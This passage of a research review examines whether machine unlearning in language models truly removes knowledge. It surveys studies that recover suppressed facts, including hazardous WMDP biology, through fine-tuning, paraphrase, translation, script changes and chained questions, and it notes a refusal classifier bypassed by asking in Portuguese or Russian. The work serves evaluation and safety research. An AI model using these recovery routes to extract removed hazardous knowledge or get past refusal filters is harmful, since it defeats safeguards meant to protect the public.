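Further training gives stronger evidence that the knowledge survived. After Doshi and Cooper Stickland trained this RMU model on ordinary web text, it scored 65.7%, almost matching the original model's 66.3%. Ordinary web text is unlikely to have taught it that much specialized biology, so the knowledge must have been in the model all along. Rewording could not bring it out, as one would expect if RMU had suppressed it on nearly all prompts. Jang and colleagues were right that rewording barely helps with this model, but that is not evidence that the knowledge was removed.

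The two studies also differ on worked examples. These helped in five of the 12 cases in Doshi and Cooper Stickland's study, which took them from other subjects, but did not help in Jang and colleagues' study, which took them from WMDP biology. The choice of subject may explain the difference, because examples from the removed subject add more of the text that unlearning had taught the models to process badly.

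### How wording affects intact models

Neither study reports how the original models score on the variants. The 78% for ELM compares the unlearned model on an altered prompt with the original on the usual prompt. If the unrelated text also lowered the original's score, from 66.5% to 60%, the unlearned model would keep 32.3 of 35 points above chance, or 92%. Experiments on models with nothing removed suggest that effects of this size are common.

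Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, trained models from scratch on different wordings of the same documents. One version was in English, another was a Spanish translation, and a third was English translated into Spanish and back. The models should have learned the same facts. But on a set of school science questions, the small English model beat the Spanish one by 5.3 points when the test program picked the answer text to which the model gave the highest probability. When the models wrote their own answers, they scored 33.1% and 33.2%.

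Janeiro and colleagues then reworded the answers. Replacing only the right answer with its most probable paraphrase raised the English models' accuracy by about 8 to 14 points, depending on the model's size. Replacing only the wrong answers in the same way lowered it by 12 or 13 points. They conclude that many errors on such tests come from mismatched phrasing, and that the models know the facts.

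But rewording only the right answer would also raise the score of a model with no knowledge of the subject. Suppose the right answer has six wordings, each of the three wrong answers has one, and the model ranks all nine at random. A wording of the right answer ranks first six times out of nine, so the model scores 67%. If instead each wrong answer has six wordings and the right answer has one, the right answer ranks first one time in 19, and the model scores 5%. Real paraphrases resemble one another, so the effect would be smaller, but it is in the same direction as the reported results.

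Their own scoring method, ParaEval, avoids this problem by giving every option up to six wordings and scoring each option by its best one:

score(*aᵢ*) = max over *j* of log P(*aᵢⱼ* | question)

where *aᵢⱼ* is wording *j* of option *i*. A guessing model is then back at about 25%. With this method, the gaps between models trained on the same knowledge shrank by 14% to 96%, depending on the test. Janeiro and colleagues use the maximum because they want to know whether the model knows the fact in any form, whereas an average would show how consistently it does. After unlearning, the maximum suits a test for surviving knowledge, and the average better reflects what an ordinary user would get.

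Doshi and Cooper Stickland, and Diamant and colleagues, both report the best score over many versions of the whole test. This measure lacks ParaEval's protection against luck, because it doesn't give the wrong answers an equal advantage. An experimenter can make up for this by computing the same best score for a reference model.

Rewording a question can raise or lower an intact model's score. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, gave six large models 100 MMLU questions in original and reworded form. Average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 56.4%. Llama-3.3-70B lost 13.6 points, while GPT-4o gained 8.9. Reddy M and Karmakar attribute the average drop to memorized test questions. With 100 questions, the standard error of each score is about five points, so some of the differences between models may be noise. GPT-4o also wrote the reworded questions,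 and their wording may have suited it.

If a developer had applied unlearning to Llama-3.3-70B and tested it only on the reworded questions, the 13.6-point drop caused by the rewording would have looked like forgetting.

### Paraphrases in recent unlearning tests

Some recent papers on unlearning do give the original model the same paraphrases. In *SAUL*, Choi, Yang and Park (2026) tested several methods on TOFU with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Their own method, also called SAUL, trains the model to forget until the loss on the forget set reaches a chosen level, then trains mainly on the retain set. One GPT model reworded every question, and another judged whether the answers matched the correct ones. All the methods were tuned on the original questions only. The table shows results for the smallest forget set, which covers two invented authors.

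| Model | Correct, original questions | Correct, reworded questions | Share of the original model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.5% | 50.0% | 100% |
| BLUR | 36.0% | 49.0% | 44% → 98% |
| PDU | 8.3% | 36.7% | 10% → 73% |
| SAUL | about 0% | 1.5% | about 0% → 3% |

BLUR, which treats forgetting and retaining as two nested problems, seems to have removed more than half of the knowledge on the original questions. On the reworded ones, it scores 49.0%, about the same as the original model's 50.0%. Comparing that 49.0% only with the original model's 82.5% on the original questions would have suggested that a good part of the knowledge was gone. PDU, which limits how much performance on the retain set may fall, shows a larger jump in score from the original questions to the reworded ones. Unlearning with these two methods seems to have depended heavily on the exact wording of the questions.

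With only 40 questions about the two authors, BLUR's rise amounts to about five more right answers and PDU's to about 11. The pattern was similar with ten authors to forget. BLUR scored 61.1% and PDU 59.0% on reworded questions, close to the original model's 61.5%. The pattern disappeared with 20 authors, when BLUR scored 28.8% on the original questions and 27.0% on the reworded ones, and PDU stayed near 1% on both. A larger forget set may have made the unlearning less dependent on wording, although the researchers also tuned some methods separately for each size.

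The original model itself fell from 82.5% to 50.0%, probably in part because it learned each TOFU fact in fixed wording. The same rewording might matter less for facts learned in ordinary training.

The rewordings may also contain errors or clues. Choi and colleagues checked them with automatic similarity measures, and the average score for meaning was 0.93. One of their printed examples asks how an author describes her gender and adds the word "herself", which is not in the original question. A model never trained on text about the author could use that word to guess the answer.

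SAUL's low score on reworded questions shows that its effect carries over to new wording, but not that the knowledge is gone. The method in *ICCU* (Pan and Wang, 2026) leaves the model's parameters unchanged and instead writes a set of rules that describe the forbidden topics. When a question resembles one of those topics, a language model reads the relevant rules and decides whether to refuse. The system refused 94% to 95% of reworded TOFU questions about the forgotten authors, about the same share as with the original wording, although Pan and Wang state that the knowledge remains in the model's parameters.

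They compared it with a simpler classifier trained on examples of questions to refuse and questions to answer. The classifier refused at least 92% of the reworded questions, but it let most of them through when they were asked in Portuguese or Russian.

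## Asking in other languages and scripts

A question in Portuguese or Russian only had to get past that classifier, because the model behind it still had the knowledge. When a developer changes the model's parameters instead, a translated prompt tests whether the change also works in other languages. The result can depend on the languages of both the question and the answer. The composer's request about Marit Oduya changes both, since a French speaker expects a French reply. An experimenter could also ask in French and require the answer in English.

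### How a fact crosses between languages

Suppose a model's training text mentions Oduya only in English. In a common account of multilingual models, the early layers process the words of the question, the middle layers represent its meaning in a form that many languages share, and the late layers turn the result into words of the answer's language. A French question can therefore retrieve the fact the model learned in English. The model may still fail at the last step if it cannot express "rhyme royal" in French.

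*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* measured this last step with TOFU. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned about TOFU's fictional authors in English scored 93% on English questions. On German questions, it scored 11% when it replied in German and 72% when told to reply in English. It understood most of the German questions and found the facts, but usually could not give the answers in German.

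Skow and colleagues found the same pattern in a much larger experiment. After training in one language, the probability of the right answer rose by 0.82 on average in that language. It rose by 0.47 when they translated only the question, and by 0.09 when they translated the answer too. These gains are measured against the model before any training on the authors, so part of each gain may come from learning how the answers are usually phrased.

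Training stores a fact where the model can retrieve it in several languages, but unlearning it in one language may not remove it from the others. Unlearning stops once the forget loss is low on the forget set, and a change at any of the three stages can achieve that. Disrupting the shared middle stage would affect every language, but if unlearning only blocked the English output, the model could still answer in French. The comparison of activations before and after unlearning found large changes only near the output, which suggests that unlearning often blocks the output instead of disrupting the shared stage.

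### Removal across 174 languages and scripts

Skow and colleagues published their benchmark in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* in September 2026. It covers 174 pairings of language and script, 101 of them in languages with little text available for training. The facts come from TOFU and LUME, a benchmark of short fiction, biographies with personal details, and Wikipedia biographies. Skow and colleagues used three families of small models: Tiny Aya, designed for many languages, Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, and Llama 3.2 with 3 billion.

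They first trained 81 models, each on the facts in a single language, using 27 languages for each family, and another 22 on mixtures of three to six languages. Each of the 103 has a matching reference model that was never trained on the forget set. They then produced 287 unlearned models, most of them by applying three methods to each single-language model. The methods were RMU, GradDiff (gradient ascent with a retain loss) and SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO that does not need the original model's probabilities.

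The table shows the percentage of the original model's advantage over the reference model that unlearning removed (100% minus the residual access). Unlearning always used the language in which the model had learned the facts.

| Method | Training language | Only question translated | Question and answer translated | Access left in the worst language | Other languages with at least 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
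| RMU | 100.2% | 91.1% | 63.5% | 75.4% | 18.0% |
| GradDiff | 99.7% | 96.4% | 110.5% | 26.2% | 71.1% |
| SimNPO | 97.2% | 91.0% | 81.8% | 49.2% | 30.0% |

The first column is close to 100% because the researchers stopped unlearning once it had closed 95% of the gap in the training language. A developer who tested only in that language would conclude that all three methods worked about equally well. But RMU leaves more than a third of the advantage in place when both the question and the answer are translated.

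Translating the answer matters more than translating the question for RMU and SimNPO, probably because of what these methods target. SimNPO makes the tokens of the original answer improbable, and a translated answer has different tokens. RMU disrupts the processing of text that resembles the forget set. The model processes the right answer during the test, so an answer in the training language triggers the disruption even when the question is translated.

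GradDiff's average of 110.5% means that it overshot the reference model overall, but the facts could still be accessible in some languages. In 58 of 70 models, at least one other language still gave access to the facts above the reference model's level, while in the remaining 12, none did.

The figures for the worst language are probably somewhat too high. Skow and colleagues counted a language only if the original model gave the right answer a probability of at least 0.10 and at least 0.05 higher than the reference model did. At that minimum margin, a change of 0.01 in the unlearned model's probability changes residual access by 20 percentage points. Between 36 and 117 languages qualified per model, so noise will often be part of the reason a language ranks worst. But the same languages were often the worst across models. After RMU, Russian had the most residual access in 27 of the 70 models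 and English in 10, so the leaks are not limited to rare languages.

All these models had learned the facts in one language. Skow and colleagues also trained nine models on the facts in six languages and ran SimNPO in only some of those languages. For eight of the nine models, English was the best single language to run it in, but doing so still left between 64% and 77% of the advantage in the other five languages. In the models that had learned the facts in one language, SimNPO left about 18% on average. A fact learned in six languages seems to need removal in more than one.

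### A change of script

Hindi speakers often type their language in Latin letters instead of its own script, Devanagari. Skow and colleagues used this to change the script while keeping the language and the answer the same. They unlearned with romanized Hindi questions and answers in Devanagari, then asked in both scripts.

One question asks which genre the invented author Kalkidan Abera mainly writes in. After unlearning, the probability of the right answer fell from 0.538 to below 0.001 when the question was romanized, but only from 0.984 to 0.955 when it was in Devanagari. The answer was identical in both cases, so the suppression depended on how the question was written. Skow and colleagues do not give the reference model's probability for this question, so some of the 0.955 may come from phrasing that any model could predict.

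The effect also appeared across 318 facts, two model families and both directions of the test. SimNPO and RMU suppressed the answer much more when the question was in the script used for unlearning. The average difference in log probability was 6.05 for SimNPO and 8.26 for RMU.

This seems to conflict with the main table, where translating only the question hardly weakened removal. One possible reason is that romanized Hindi looks unlike most other text, which would make it an easy cue to learn. The Hindi runs also lasted a fixed 100 steps, while the others continued until they had closed 95% of the gap.

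Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, used TOFU in five languages and also in romanized (Latin-letter) Hindi and Chinese. Unlearning in English carried over better to romanized Hindi than to Hindi in Devanagari. Unlearning in romanized Hindi carried over to Devanagari better than unlearning in English did. Both language and script seem to matter, so a test in one script can miss knowledge that is available in another script of the same language.

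### Paraphrases within English

The benchmark also rewords the TOFU questions in English, using 25 types of paraphrase, one of which leaves the wording unchanged as a control. To rank the types, Skow and colleagues took questions that existed in two versions and counted how often each version made the right answer more probable.

| Type of paraphrase | Wins before unlearning | Wins after SimNPO |
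|---|---|---|
| Different modal verb, such as "can" or "would" | 77.7% | 67.6% |
| Information moved into or out of a subordinate clause | 54.5% | 58.8% |
| Different sentence form, such as a request instead of a question | 53.7% | 58.1% |
| Different word order | 37.6% | 41.7% |

Changing the modal verb left the answer most accessible in all three model families. But this rewording had an even larger lead before unlearning, so it probably made the questions easier from the start, and only 28 questions had a version with a changed modal verb. Subordinate clauses and changes of sentence form did relatively better after unlearning than before, which is better evidence that they avoid some of the suppression, though the gains are only about four points.

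In one example, the model after unlearning assigned an author's name a probability of 0.827 when the request began with "Tell me" and 0.621 when a question about the same author was reordered. Both versions keep most of the cues, including the language and the author's birthplace and date of birth. The differences between paraphrases are small compared with the effect of changing the script in the Hindi example.

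### Which languages share the effect

*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* varied the language of unlearning separately from the language in which the model had learned the facts. For each of five languages, the researchers trained a model on the TOFU authors in that language, then trained it to answer "I don't know" to questions about two of those authors in one of the five languages. They repeated this with five different pairs of authors. The table shows the change in score, in percentage points, on questions in the language of the original training.

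| Learned in | Score before | Unlearned in English | In Chinese | In German | In Russian | In Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93% | −90 | −7 | −17 | −13 | −16 |
| Chinese | 82% | 0 | −77 | +2 | +2 | +6 |
| German | 90% | −41 | −3 | −86 | −10 | −8 |
| Russian | 95% | −10 | −6 | −11 | −90 | −3 |
| Turkish | 99% | −55 | −17 | −29 | −16 | −95 |

A model that had learned facts in Turkish answered only 11% of questions correctly in English, yet unlearning in English cut its Turkish score by more than half. A developer can therefore weaken knowledge by unlearning in a language in which the model rarely answers correctly. Unlearning in English had little effect on facts learned in Russian and none on facts learned in Chinese, the two languages tested that do not use the Latin alphabet.

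The researchers conclude that unlearning carries over more to other languages when it is done in a language with a lot of training text, such as English or Chinese. The table supports this for English, but Chinese did worse than German as a language for unlearning facts learned in English, Russian or Turkish. Shared script or vocabulary may therefore matter more than the amount of text.

Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Amnesia*, trained Aya-Expanse, an 8-billion-parameter model, on facts about TOFU's fictional authors in ten languages. They then used three methods to make the model unlearn two of those authors in one language at a time. The unlearning mostly affected only that language. This fits Skow and colleagues' result for models that had learned the facts in six languages.

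One example concerns Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, an invented author who won the Prix Goncourt. After unlearning in English, the model answered the English question with a made-up prize but the French question with the Prix Goncourt. After unlearning in French, it failed in both languages, though its French answer just repeated part of his name. The French question also called him "Al-Koweïtien", because the translation program had translated his surname. The changed name, as well as the change of language, may have helped bring the answer back.

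The effect was often stronger in one direction. After unlearning in English, the right answers in Russian kept 38% of their earlier probability, while after unlearning in Russian, those in English kept 20%. These ratios were not compared with a reference model, so some of the remaining probability may not depend on knowledge of the author. Farashah and colleagues also compared the results with measures of how much languages differ. Difference in grammar was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.35 to 0.40, but it accounts for only about 12% to 16% of the variation between language pairs, which is too little for a developer to decide which languages are safe to leave untested.

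### Unlearning in several languages at once

If unlearning in one language is not enough, a developer can translate the forget set into others. Lu and Koehn (2024) found in *Learn and Unlearn in Multilingual LLMs Safety* that the choice of languages made a large difference. They trained versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on news articles, some with false claims added. The true articles were always in English, and the false ones were in one of nine languages. The version trained on false claims in Hausa repeated 82 of 100 when asked in Hausa, but at most 11 in any other language.

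They then applied gradient ascent with a retain loss, using newly written articles that contained the same claims. When the false claims had come from English text, unlearning in English removed 94% of the false answers, whatever the language of the question. When the claims had come from another language, the results depended on the languages used for unlearning:

| Unlearned in | Effect on false answers |
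|---|---|
| English only | Down 90% in English and 63% in widely used languages; little or no drop in some rarer ones |
| The language of the false articles only | Down 97% in that language and 84% in rarer languages; up 11% in English |
| Twenty other languages | Up 30% in English, 25% in widely used languages and 117% in rarer ones |
| English and the language of the false articles | Nearly all gone in every language |

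Lu and Koehn attribute the increases to unlearning pushing the false claims into other languages. Their experiment does not test that explanation directly, and a 117% rise from a low starting count may be only a few extra answers. They offer better evidence for why unlearning in English alone fails. When they asked in a rarer language about a false claim, the model often replied in the language of the false articles, so it seems to have drawn on that text more directly.

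Lizzo and Heck got the opposite result from unlearning in many languages. When they unlearned in every language except one, forgetting improved in the omitted language, whichever it was. Lu and Koehn's twenty languages included several that the model probably knew very little of, such as Dyula and Kamba, which may explain the difference. Lizzo and Heck also favor a different kind of method, their own UNLEARN, which finds and removes the directions in the model's parameters associated with the facts. Only UNLEARN met TOFU's criterion for forgetting across languages in their tests.

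Lu and Koehn's successful combination requires the developer to know which languages the knowledge came from. Using every language avoids that problem but has a cost. Skow and colleagues compared three options on their nine six-language models:

| Unlearned in | Answers that fully reveal a removed fact | Gibberish answers | Drop in probability of retained facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 55.3% | 3.1% | 0.129 |
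| Best three languages | 19.6% | 12.9% | 0.105 |
| All six languages | 13.7% | 16.9% | 0.130 |

They conclude that unlearning in every language does more damage to the model's other abilities. The rise in gibberish is clear, but it was measured in answers about the authors the model was supposed to forget. On facts the model should have kept, unlearning in all six languages did almost the same damage as unlearning in English alone. Unlearning in the best three languages did less damage, though part of that advantage comes from picking the three after seeing the results.

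Skow and colleagues therefore designed a method, COVER, to choose a few languages in advance. It uses harmless facts to measure how much more closely the model's activations on a question match those on its translation than those on the translation of another question. It then picks languages that together match the remaining ones well. This reduced residual access in the remaining languages by 7.8% to 27.3% compared with the average choice of three languages. In one test on LUME, residual access was 32% instead of 41%, so nearly a third of the advantage remained.

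### Translation errors and weak languages

A low score in a rare language may mean only that the model cannot read the question. Skow and colleagues tested their three models on Belebele, a four-option reading exam. In Nyanja, a language of southern Africa, the models scored between 25.6% and 29.7%, about what guessing would give, compared with 74% to 91% in English. They could not have revealed a removed fact in Nyanja even if they still contained it. Skow and colleagues therefore left out languages in which the original model showed too little of the knowledge.

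Lizzo and Heck found that unlearning between English and Spanish failed with every method on Llama 2 and Mistral, which are mainly English models, while the models' other abilities stayed intact. They suspect that the models had memorized the Spanish text without understanding it, and they excluded both models from the main analysis. Unlearning across languages worked better in newer models with better language skills. But users can also question a more capable model in more languages, so results from small models could underestimate or overestimate how well unlearning works in large ones.

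Translation errors can make a model seem to have lost a fact. If a program mistranslates the name of Oduya's stanza form, the model will assign a low probability to the answer marked correct, whether or not it knows the fact. A reference model helps because the same error lowers the score of every model being compared, but it cannot correct the mistranslated answer.

Skow and colleagues translated their questions with GPT-5.2-chat. GPT-5.4 chose these translations over those from NLLB, an established translation program, 94.8% of the time in 40 languages. Both GPT models come from OpenAI, so its choices may reflect a bias toward a familiar style. The researchers excluded four languages from training based on automatic checks. In 19 languages, more than half of the question-answer pairs failed when a program tried to translate them back into English.

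A separate test used 100 news documents that people, not machines, had translated into eight languages. COVER helped less there, cutting residual access by 6.1% for Aya and 2.6% for Qwen on prompts from the start of a document, and by 2.0% and 0.9% on prompts from the middle.

### Facts from ordinary training

In all the experiments so far in this section, except one test on stereotypes, researchers first taught the model the facts they then removed. Models learn hazardous knowledge in ordinary training, where the same fact may appear in many documents and several languages. If most of those documents are in English, unlearning in English may carry over to other languages about as well as it did for the false claims from English articles. If the model has read the same material in several languages, the six-language models are a closer match, and unlearning in English would leave most of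 the knowledge accessible in the other languages. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* cautions that facts from ordinary training may respond differently.

In an early study, *Cross-Lingual Unlearning of Selective Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, Choi, Min and Choo (2024) tested unlearning on what models had learned in ordinary training. They used the multilingual models XGLM and BLOOM, with up to 3 billion parameters, and applied unlearning to the English versions of 32 sentences that exist in many languages. BLOOM's ability to predict the next token in the other versions hardly changed.

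They call this ability memorization, but there is little sign that the model had memorized the sentences. Before unlearning, the larger BLOOM model predicted 35.8% of the tokens in the English target sentences and 36.6% in other sentences not targeted for removal. The experiment therefore shows that making an English sentence improbable does not make its translation improbable, but it is weaker evidence about whether a fact survives unlearning.

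Choi, Min and Choo also removed 32 real facts, such as which country Paris is the capital of, by unlearning them in nine languages together. Their method keeps the model close to the original in languages where the original is confident, and otherwise lets it learn from the retained text. The larger BLOOM model's accuracy on the targeted facts fell from 50.0% to 19.8% in English, and from 24.4% to 6.3% on average in five other widely used languages. Its English accuracy on facts it was meant to keep stayed at about 47%. Unlearning in several languages can therefore suppress facts from ordinary training in all those languages, but the study did not test languages left out of the unlearning.

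Farashah and colleagues trained their model to stop choosing answers that reflected stereotypes about nationalities, which it had picked up in ordinary training. Training in English reduced such answers in all ten languages, whereas the effect of removing invented authors had mostly been limited to one. The stereotypes' origin in ordinary training may not explain this difference, because the researchers also rewarded the model for choosing "Unknown", and a habit of choosing that option could spread between languages without the model losing any knowledge.

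The most direct evidence on hazardous subjects is still Doshi and Cooper Stickland's test with translated WMDP questions, although much of the gain came from the models answering more often. Data filtering has been tested even less across languages. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models only on English text, so their results cannot show how much a filter based on English terms would miss in a multilingual dataset.

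## Asking indirectly

Rewording or translating the quiz question about Marit Oduya usually leaves her name in place, and the name may be the cue that triggers suppression. An indirect question can avoid both the name and the usual wording. A novelist whom models already know makes this easier to see, so suppose a developer has tried to remove a model's knowledge of Stephen King.

An alias question about Stephen King uses another name for him, such as Stephen Edwin King, or describes him without naming him. A chained question identifies him through other facts. For example, "Who wrote the book whose protagonist is Jack Torrance?" requires the model to connect Torrance to *The Shining* and *The Shining* to King. The answer to a deduction question follows from facts that were not removed. If a developer removes the fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings from a model that knows the Harry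 Potter novels, the model can still work it out because it knows that Arthur and Molly Weasley are the parents of both.

A right answer proves different things in the last two cases. Unless the model guesses, it can complete the Torrance chain only if its parameters still hold some connection between King and the book. But it can deduce that Ron and Ginny are siblings even if its parameters hold no trace of that fact.

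### Questions built from what the model knew

Shah, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Unlearning Mirage*, wrote a program that generates such questions for any person or subject. Before unlearning, the program queries the model about King and converts the replies into short statements such as (Stephen King, wrote, *The Shining*). It then queries the model about each new name in those statements, going up to three steps out and following fewer names at each step. The program also uses the model to decide which statements are relevant to King and which names refer to the same thing. This produces a map of that particular model's knowledge, with about 140 names and concepts for a typical famous person from RWKU.

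The program samples 100 questions of each kind from the map. A three-step question might ask who is married to the author of the book whose protagonist is Jack Torrance (Tabitha King). The test includes only questions the original model answered correctly.

Shah and colleagues ran 12 unlearning methods on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Nine were versions of gradient ascent, NPO and DPO, with and without a retain loss. Another only added a statement to the prompt that the model no longer knew the person. The eleventh, task vectors, trains the model further on the forget set and subtracts the resulting change from the original parameters. The twelfth, ULD, trains a small assistant model on the forget set and subtracts the assistant's output from the main model's.

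| Accuracy on RWKU people | Direct | Two-step | Three-step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 98.6% | 97.2% | 84.1% |
| Average of 12 methods | 20.1% | 27.0% | 33.9% |
| Average as a share of the original | 20% | 28% | 40% |
| ULD (lowest) | 11.2% | 18.7% | 28.1% |
| Task vectors (highest) | 28.3% | 44.5% | 54.1% |

Accuracy after unlearning rose with each step added to the question for all 12 methods, and it also rose this way on two other models. When the researchers replaced the names in the middle of two-step questions with aliases, average accuracy rose by another 2.4 points, to 29.4%. Prompting the model to work through the steps one at a time made no difference.

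Most of the forgetting still carried over to the chained questions, where the model lost 72% of its two-step accuracy. The methods ranked in much the same order as on RWKU's own questions (a correlation of 0.87), so a developer would usually choose the same method with either set of questions.

It is less clear that the rise from 20% to 34% comes from the model revealing removed facts. The three-step question about Tabitha King tests a different fact from the direct question about *The Shining*, so the columns do not measure the same knowledge. Removal may simply have done less harm to answers further from King. Facts that the model should have kept followed that pattern, with average accuracy of 61.7% one step away from the removed facts and 67.7% two steps away. Each figure is also an average of three runs that each removed only 1% of the benchmark's 200 people, so it covers six people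 at most. The original model scored 84.1% on the three-step questions, but it should have scored 100% if the program had kept only questions that model could answer.

The test may also understate the leak. To answer the Torrance question, the model needs the link between Torrance and *The Shining*, which it was supposed to keep but may have lost. If such links survived 61.7% of the time, independently of the final step, the model completed that step in 27.0 / 61.7 = 44% of the cases where it still could. This estimate is rough because a model may also have learned to connect Torrance with King directly.

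Shah and colleagues also tried their method on the Harry Potter novels in MUSE. After gradient ascent, the model scored zero on both of MUSE's tests for remaining knowledge but answered 20.5% of the two-step questions. In the same table, that model has a usefulness score of zero on MUSE and 84.3% on ordinary questions about relationships. A single model is very unlikely to produce both results, which suggests that the two sets of scores come from different models.

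### Whether chained questions take another route

Shah and colleagues propose that the leaks occur because unlearning disrupts mainly the model's middle layers, so an answer that forms later survives. They used PatchScopes, a tool that inserts the activations from one layer into a separate prompt and has the model put them into words. On the direct question about *The Shining*, "Stephen King" appeared in the middle layers. On the Torrance question, *The Shining* appeared somewhere in layers 1 to 11, and King only in layers 12 to 32. After unlearning, the direct question almost never led to King, while the Torrance question still led first to *The Shining* and then to King.

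The evidence for this is one worked example, chosen because unlearning had blocked the direct question but not the chained one. It shows where King's name appears, but not whether that explains why the model still answers the chained question. A stronger test would copy the original model's middle-layer activations into the unlearned model while it processes the direct question. If this restored the answer, the damage would be in those layers.

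The explanation also fits poorly with *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, where unlearning changed the activations mainly near the output. Damage there should hurt late-forming answers most. The two studies used different models and methods, so both could be right. A simpler possible explanation for the leak is that the title *The Shining* triggers suppression, and the Torrance question omits it. Shah and colleagues present their analysis as a source of intuition and leave a quantitative study to others.

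### Six kinds of reasoning

A larger comparison found no general advantage for chains. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, combined facts from Wikidata and the Harry Potter novels into questions with six logical structures. They tested six unlearning methods on three models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. Their measure, forget quality, is the share of the original accuracy that unlearning removed:

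1 − (accuracy after / accuracy before)

The last column of the table averages the results over the 18 pairings of model and method. A lower figure means that more answers survived.

| Kind of question | Example | Accuracy removed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | What kind of animal is Hedwig? | 44% |
| Chain | In which continent did Louis Joseph hold citizenship? | 43% |
| Alias | A fact about Lily Potter, asked about Lily Evans | 47% |
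| Shared property | What do Hedwig and Pigwidgeon have in common? | 53% |
| Rule applied to a case | What must Harry do as a Quidditch Seeker? | 36% |
| Elimination | Who is the minister, if not Scrimgeour? | 39% |
| Reasoning back from a failed result | Dumbledore's students learn advanced magic and X does not; what follows? | 34% |

Chained questions leaked more than direct ones in 10 of the 18 pairings and less in the other eight. The conflict with Shah and colleagues may come partly from how much knowledge unlearning removed. The methods here removed less than half of the accuracy on direct questions, compared with about 80% in *The Unlearning Mirage*, and a chain can't reveal a hidden fact if the model still answers the direct question correctly. Unlearning removed at least 70% of direct accuracy in only three pairings, and chains leaked more in two of those and less in the third.

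Qian and colleagues emphasize the structures in the last rows, where the most accuracy survived. But someone who has never heard of Hogwarts could conclude from the wording of the question about Dumbledore's students that X is not his student. Good performance on such questions shows that the model can still reason, and some unlearned models did better on them than the originals. One method removed only 6% of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy on direct questions but 71% on elimination questions, which looks more like damage to the model's reasoning than forgetting.

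The chain in the table has a related weakness. The removed fact is that Louis Joseph was a citizen of France, and the expected answer is Europe. A model that has lost this fact can still guess the continent from the name. There are roughly 200 countries but few continents, so adding a step can make the answer easier to guess. Neither Qian and colleagues nor Shah and colleagues asked a reference model the same questions to measure how easy the answers are to guess.

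Qian and colleagues also took questions that the models no longer answered and tried three ways of recovering the answers: drawing five samples, repeating the question's key words, and storing the parameters with less precision. Multi-step questions had the higher recovery rate in 40 of 54 comparisons, but guessing complicates this finding too. For sampling, one right answer in five counted as a success, which favors questions with few plausible answers.

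### Describing a person without the name

*ShadowBench* (Maharjan and Liu, 2026) makes guessing harder. Its multiple-choice questions give one fact about an unnamed person and ask which other fact is true of the same person. The wrong options describe people of the same gender and a similar generation, so a model can't identify the answer from a date or a pronoun.

Models with no knowledge removed also score lower when the question leaves out the name. Qwen3-8B, a small model that reasons in writing before it answers, scored 74% on questions about well-known technology figures when they were named and 62% when they were not. On little-known entertainers, GPT-5.4 dropped about 21 points and Claude Sonnet 4.6 about 17.

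Maharjan and Liu then applied three unlearning methods to make Qwen forget Elon Musk. They tested the resulting models only on questions that the original model had answered correctly by working out that an unnamed person was Musk. The unlearned models still got 58% to 69% right and wrote Musk's name in their reasoning about nine times out of ten.

Two of these methods had barely affected the direct answers, though. Word overlap with the correct answers was 0.311 before unlearning and 0.272 and 0.282 afterwards. Only NPO lowered it much, to 0.112, and the NPO model still got 65% of the questions that didn't name the person right. This is the study's clearest case of a model answering indirect questions about facts it fails to give when asked directly. Some of the NPO model's errors came from general damage, since its accuracy also fell to 76% on people it should have remembered.

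The NPO model's behavior doesn't fit well with the idea that a name triggers suppression. It wrote Musk's name itself in 92% of its replies, and often then chose the right option. In a separate check on 50 questions that Qwen had answered correctly, an instruction not to mention the name cut accuracy from 100% to 63%. The name seems to help the model get from one fact to the other. A model that reasons in writing can supply a missing cue itself, so removing the name from a prompt does not necessarily remove it from the text the model works with.

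For little-known people, the unlearned models never wrote the name but still scored 60% to 90%. Maharjan and Liu conclude that the models link the two facts directly. The models could also have got some of that score by judging which facts sound plausible together. A comparison with a reference model would have shown how much.

### Facts the model can deduce

In the Weasley example, removing the sibling fact alone achieves little. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, define a stricter goal. Let *K* be the facts that a model knows, *U* the facts that unlearning removed, and *R* a set of rules for deducing facts from other facts. Ω(*K* \ *U*, *R*) is everything the model still knows plus everything that follows from it. The model has deeply unlearned a fact *k* if

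*k* ∉ Ω(*K* \ *U*, *R*)

A minimal deep unlearning set is a set of facts whose removal leaves *k* neither known nor deducible, but putting any of them back makes *k* known or deducible again. Suppose *k* is the fact that Ron and Ginny are siblings, and the model also knows that Arthur is the father of each and Molly is the mother of each. One minimal set consists of the sibling fact, Ron's father and Ron's mother. Recall is the share of a minimal set that unlearning removed, using whichever set gives the highest share. A method that removed only the sibling fact and Ron's father would have a recall of 2/3, and *k* would still be deducible through Molly. Accuracy is the share of all other facts that the model keeps.

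Wu and colleagues invented 100 people with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts, and wrote 48 rules that connect the relationships. They taught the facts to four models, then tried to remove each of 55 relationships separately. None of the four unlearning methods they tested reached 0.8 on both recall and accuracy. With recall of at least 0.8, the highest accuracy was 0.77, from gradient ascent on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. Making one fact hard to deduce thus removed nearly a quarter of the others, or about 160 facts. Other family relationships were affected most. Gradient ascent could remove the target fact alone without much loss, but deep unlearning, which also keeps the model from deducing the fact, can require removing more than ten facts for one relationship.

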